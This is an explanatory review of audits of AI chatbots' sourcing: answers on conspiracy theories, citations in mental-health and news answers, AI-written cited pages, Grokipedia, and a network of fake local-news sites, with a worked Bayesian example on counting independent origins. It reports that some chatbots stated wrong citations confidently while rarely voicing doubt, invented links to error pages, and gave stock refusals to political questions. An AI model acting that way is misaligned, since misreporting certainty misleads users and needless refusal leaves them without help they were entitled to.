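In *Just Asking Questions* (2025), FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues examined how chatbots answered questions about nine conspiracy theories. They asked the questions in November 2024, in the voice of someone "casually curious". Five theories were old, including chemtrails and the claim that the American government was behind the 9/11 attacks, and four were new, including the claim that Democrats had created Hurricane Milton. The products included Perplexity and Copilot, which were built around search, and ChatGPT 3.5, a plain chatbot. All the models are now very old, so the results are mostly useful for showing what can go wrong.

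The chatbots usually described the theory and countered it with facts, and Perplexity did so most consistently. Gemini 1.5 Flash gave stock refusals to 36 questions, mainly on politics, and suggested trying Google Search. Refusing avoids endorsing anything, but it leaves a curious person to look elsewhere without help.

Grok-2 Mini did worst in its "Fun Mode", which joked about whether Donald Trump had rigged the 2024 election and left the question open. When asked where to learn more about 9/11 as an inside job, it said the theory was debunked, then listed sites that promote it and noted the criticisms of each. FitzGerald and colleagues count this as spreading conspiracist material. That seems fair when the user is wondering whether the theory is true, but someone studying the movement would need those sites as primary sources for what its members believe.

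Nearly all the chatbots gave their most noncommittal answers about the assassination of John F. Kennedy. The researchers think this partly reflects real gaps in the evidence, but they still want firmer answers. They count government reports as "verified sources", but in 1979 a committee of the US House of Representatives concluded that Kennedy was probably the victim of a conspiracy, relying heavily on a sound recording that a scientific panel later rejected. An assistant that used only the committee's report would miss that correction.

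Questions that assumed the theory was true drew a rebuttal slightly more often (78%) than neutral questions (73%). Claims about a plot to replace white people, or about Haitian immigrants eating pets, drew the most open disapproval but fewer pointers to verified sources. This is unhelpful for someone who half believes the claim, because disapproval gives them nothing to check.

### Mental health questions

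In a newer audit, *Sources of Truth*, Nguyen, Noorily and colleagues (2026) asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews ordinary health questions about subjects such as the symptoms of bipolar disorder and the side effects of antidepressants. They recorded 15,942 citations between 25 June and 20 July 2026. In English, government sites and commercial health sites each supplied 22.6% of citations, and academic sources supplied 21.6%. Ten domains accounted for 43.6%.

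Commercial sites' share of citations was highest (33.7%) on questions about medication, where sites such as GoodRx have something to sell. On whether a treatment works, 56.9% of citations went to academic sources, which is a good sign for questions like the one about homeopathy. But the study sorted sites by the type of organisation that runs them. This can mislead on homeopathy, because pages from an Indian government ministry that promotes it would count as government sources.

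The researchers also tested a piece of common advice, which is to ask the chatbot for its sources. They added "List your Sources." to every question and counted the average number of citations:

| Product | Question only | With the request |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 27.3 | 37.2 |
| Perplexity | 9.2 | 10.3 |
| Google AI Overviews | 13.4 | 12.3 |

Even ChatGPT's increase is uncertain, because a few very long lists raise its average. Its typical answer had about as many citations as the others' answers. The kinds of source hardly changed, with government sites gaining 2.1 percentage points and commercial health sites 1.6. Asking for sources in general doesn't tell the assistant which ones to prefer. Asking for systematic reviews, or for the text of a ruling, might work better, but the study did not test that.

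Changing the language had a larger effect. The researchers asked three of the questions in six other languages, and the average number of citations fell from 12.3 in English to 9.2. ChatGPT cited nothing in 33% of its answers in Twi, a language spoken in Ghana, and in 23% of its answers in Japanese. AI Overviews cited nothing in 30% of its answers in Hindi. Perplexity stayed between 8.6 and 10.2 citations in every language.

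Questions in Spanish mostly led to Spanish-language pages on US government sites, and only 11.3% of citations went to sites with a Spanish-speaking country's domain. Someone in Mexico who asks about a crisis line could easily get an American one. But everyone who ran the searches was in the United States, which may have skewed the results towards American sites.

Some links had nothing to do with the question. An answer about anxiety medication cited Wikipedia's article on mayonnaise alongside a dozen links to the Mayo Clinic. A Hindi question about diagnosing depression brought up tickets for the musical *Hamilton*, apparently because doctors use the Hamilton Depression Rating Scale. These errors are harmless, but Nguyen and colleagues point out that someone could exploit them by giving a misleading site a name close to a trusted one. The American College of Pediatricians' name has misled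 people in the same way.

### Copies and invented links

The mental health audit checked who ran the cited sites, but not whether the links worked or led to the origin of a claim. The Tow Center, a journalism research group at Columbia University, tested this for news in February 2025 and published the results as *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* in the *Columbia Journalism Review* (CJR). The researchers took an excerpt from each of 200 articles, ten articles from each of 20 publishers. They asked eight AI search tools to name each article's headline, publisher, date and web address, 1,600 queries in total. They picked excerpts for which an ordinary Google search showed the original among its first three results.

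The tools gave wrong answers to more than 60% of the queries. Perplexity had the lowest error rate, at 37%, and Grok 3 had the highest, at 94%. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 articles but expressed doubt only 15 times. The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok got more answers right than the free ones but also more wrong, because they declined less often.

The tools sometimes linked to a reprint instead of the original article. Perplexity Pro did this for three of the ten *Texas Tribune* articles, even though Perplexity had a partnership with the paper. *USA Today* blocks ChatGPT's crawler, and ChatGPT cited a Yahoo News reprint of one of the paper's articles. A faithful reprint is nearly as good as the original for someone who wants to read the article, but it is worse for someone judging the source, because the link shows the republisher's name and the reprint may lack later corrections.

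Invented links were a more serious fault. Of Grok 3's 200 answers, 154 cited addresses that led to error pages, and more than half of Gemini's did too. Such links have probably become much less common. In September 2026, Amani and colleagues published a study in which only 1–2% of citations led to pages that did not exist. The tasks differ, so comparing the figures does not give an exact measure of the improvement.

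Few people paste in a paragraph and ask where it came from, as the Tow Center did. But an assistant has to do something very similar when it looks for the original of an unattributed quotation from a fatwa or a trial report. In this test, the tools were much worse at finding the source than a plain search engine was.

### Six chatbots on the day's news

A more recent study, Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), tested six chatbots on 2,100 multiple-choice questions from 9 to 22 February 2026. Researchers wrote the questions from same-day reports by six regional BBC services. Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% correctly, Grok 4 95.0% and Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%. Accuracy was 16 or 17 points lower in a separate check without multiple-choice options, so these scores somewhat overstate how well the systems answer news questions.

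Assistants often answered correctly without linking to the BBC report behind the question. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its responses, GPT-5 in 0.2% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in none. Yet GPT-5 and Claude were among the five strongest systems, which together answered only 5–8% of questions wrongly in the five services other than Hindi. GPT-5 and Claude presumably found the same facts elsewhere.

The BBC tells AI companies not to collect its pages and has threatened legal action against those that do. The researchers think this explains most of the difference, so an assistant may cite the original less often because its maker respects the publisher's wishes. Such an assistant can still show where a story came from by linking to the page it read and, if that page credits the BBC, saying so. The low figures also don't prove that the assistants cited copies, since another outlet may have reported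 the same event independently.

The chatbots did worst in Hindi, averaging 79.3% correct, compared with 88.9–91.3% in the other services. They seemed to handle the language well enough, but often failed to find the Hindi report and answered from an English page on the same subject. One question asked what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The BBC's Hindi article gave 7%, but the model answered 10%, using an English industry site that gave 10–12%. English Wikipedia was the most cited site for Hindi questions.

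This kind of substitution caused 32.7% of all errors, and failure to find relevant pages caused another 38.8%. The problem could be worse on religious questions. An assistant that can't find an Urdu fatwa on music may answer from an English page about Islamic law in general, and the user would have no sign that it had used a different source.

The researchers also changed a detail in some of the American and Canadian questions so that they rested on a false premise. Grok 4 still answered 70.0% correctly, but GPT-5 fell to 19.0%. Gemini 3 Pro noticed the false premise 80% of the time but answered only 55% correctly, evidently because it sometimes went on to answer as though the premise were true.

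### Pages written by AI

A working link to an AI-written page can still fail to lead readers to the original source, because such pages often have no named author and may not show which sources the model used. In *Synthetic Sources*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Pangram, a program that estimates whether a text came from AI, flagged about 16% of the 19,154 cited pages they were able to read as AI-written.

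| Engine | Cited pages flagged as AI-written |
|---|---|
| Copilot | 27.8% |
| Gemini | 14.7% |
| Perplexity | 9.4% |
| ChatGPT | 7.3% |

The true share could be higher, because Pangram missed about 31% of a sample from sites that journalists had identified as AI-written, though it made no errors on 200 human texts and 200 AI texts. However, nobody could confirm that the flagged pages were AI-written. The study is also inconsistent about topics. It reports that environmental questions had the largest share of AI-written sources, but its figures are 13.3% for the environment and 16.3% for health.

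Flagged pages appeared on respectable sites, including PubMed Central, a US government archive of biomedical papers. The study counts the archive as a government source, although outside researchers write the papers. Some of these researchers may have used AI only to polish their English, which is weak evidence about whether their findings are sound.

Of the flagged pages, 97.1% came from outside the 25 most cited domains. An assistant could avoid most of them by citing only well-known sites, but it would also lose small journals and specialist sites. It would do better to check whether a page names its author and sources. The site factually.co, which had 28 flagged pages, describes itself as an AI-powered research tool. When an assistant cites such a page, it is summarising another model's summary, and each retelling loses some of the original.

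### Grokipedia

The best-known AI-written source is Grokipedia, the online encyclopedia that xAI launched in October 2025 as a rival to Wikipedia. The Guardian found that GPT-5.2 cited it nine times in answers to more than a dozen questions, according to Ammon News' reprint of the report, *Latest ChatGPT model uses Elon Musk’s Grokipedia as source, tests reveal*. ChatGPT cited Grokipedia on obscure subjects, such as the ownership of Iranian companies. It did not cite Grokipedia when asked directly about subjects on which the encyclopedia was known for falsehoods, such as HIV.

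In one case ChatGPT repeated details about the historian Richard Evans that the Guardian had already shown to be false. OpenAI replied that its search draws on a broad range of sources and viewpoints and filters out links associated with severe harms. The evidence that Claude also cites Grokipedia is anecdotal.

The reports are true, but the practice seems to be rare. Everything-PR's *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) relays a count by Ahrefs, a search-marketing company, of 24.9 million AI citations for Wikipedia and 356,200 for Grokipedia, or about 70 to one. We can't infer much about everyday use from nine citations in a small set of chosen questions, though they fit the pattern of data voids.

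Citing Grokipedia is not wrong in itself, as the German technology site heise notes in *ChatGPT uses Grokipedia*. Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, criticises its errors but finds it good at turning up details from obscure parts of the web. Its own sources need checking, though. Indicator's *Grokipedia cites a Nazi forum and fringe conspiracy websites* counted 34 citations of the conspiracy site InfoWars, a tiny number for an encyclopedia of its size. At least one of them is defensible, because an article on the theory that the Clintons had people killed cites InfoWars as a primary source for what InfoWars published.

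Grokipedia can also be out of date. According to Techdirt, an investigation by Lawfare, an American site on law and security, found that Grokipedia had stopped accepting updates in April 2026. Its page on SpaceX did not mention the company's stock market launch in June. The Russian business site rb.ru reports that updates have since resumed.

Paoli (2025) reports in *Elon Musk's 'Grokipedia' cites Wikipedia as a source* that xAI generates some of Grokipedia's content from Wikipedia, so an answer that cites both may be citing one text twice. When Grokipedia adds something, such as its stronger claims about an Iranian phone company's links to the government, the addition could come from a new source or be a hallucination, and the assistant has to open the reference to find out which.

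### Several pages with one origin

Some people build sites to make one source look like several. Huo's investigation for the American broadcaster NPR, *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (2026), found that ChatGPT was citing a network of such sites before the 2026 midterm elections, while Google's products avoided promoting them. Bot Mutiny's summary, *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News That Promote Democratic House Candidates* (2026), reports that ChatGPT cited the network in 19 of its responses, about half of those in NPR's test.

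NPR asked ChatGPT which House candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability. ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first, said he had the most detailed published plan, and cited the *Kalamazoo Beacon*. The *Beacon* presents itself as a local newspaper, but all 16 of its stories are about McCann. A second site publishes opinion articles urging people to vote for him. The *Beacon* belongs to a group of 37 sites that the security firm VisionHeight has identified. NPR could not find out who runs them.

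Suppose an assistant finds the same favourable claim about a candidate on five sites like these. It thinks there is a 20% chance that the claim is true, which is odds of 1 to 4. Suppose also that a site is twice as likely to publish the claim if it is true as if it is false. Then:

odds afterwards = odds before × 2^*n*

where *n* is the number of independent origins. Five independent sites multiply the odds by 32, which gives 8 to 1, or an 89% chance that the claim is true. If all five repeat one origin, *n* is 1, the odds become 1 to 2 and the chance is only 33%. An assistant that counts pages would be confident of a claim that is probably false. Language models are prone to this mistake, as the repetition experiments showed.

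The assistant could check whether pages share a source by comparing them for unusual phrases, identical figures and, above all, shared mistakes. Two reporters working independently can easily get the same date right, but they are unlikely to misspell a name in the same way. If one page is older or credits another, the assistant can use that to trace the claim back towards its origin.

It should then open each site's home page. This would probably have been enough for the *Beacon*, because a real local newspaper writes about more than one person. Lateral reading would show whether anyone else had described its owners or staff. The assistant could also compare registration dates and page designs, since "newspapers" that appeared in the same month with the same layout may well have the same owner.

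The assistant needs to check for both shared ownership and shared evidence, because either can occur without the other. Two newspapers with the same owner may each send a reporter, and two unrelated newspapers may print the same agency story. If the five pages add nothing to one another, the assistant should count them as one source and say that it does not know who is behind them.

For McCann, it could then read the plan itself and his opponents' plans, because "most detailed" is a comparison that pages about one candidate can't support.

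These checks can fail when AI has reworded a story so thoroughly that no unusual phrase survives, although the same facts and omissions often will. Opening more pages also takes time and money, so an assistant can't do it for every sentence. It makes most sense for an answer's main claim, especially when all the support comes from unfamiliar sites that agree with one another.
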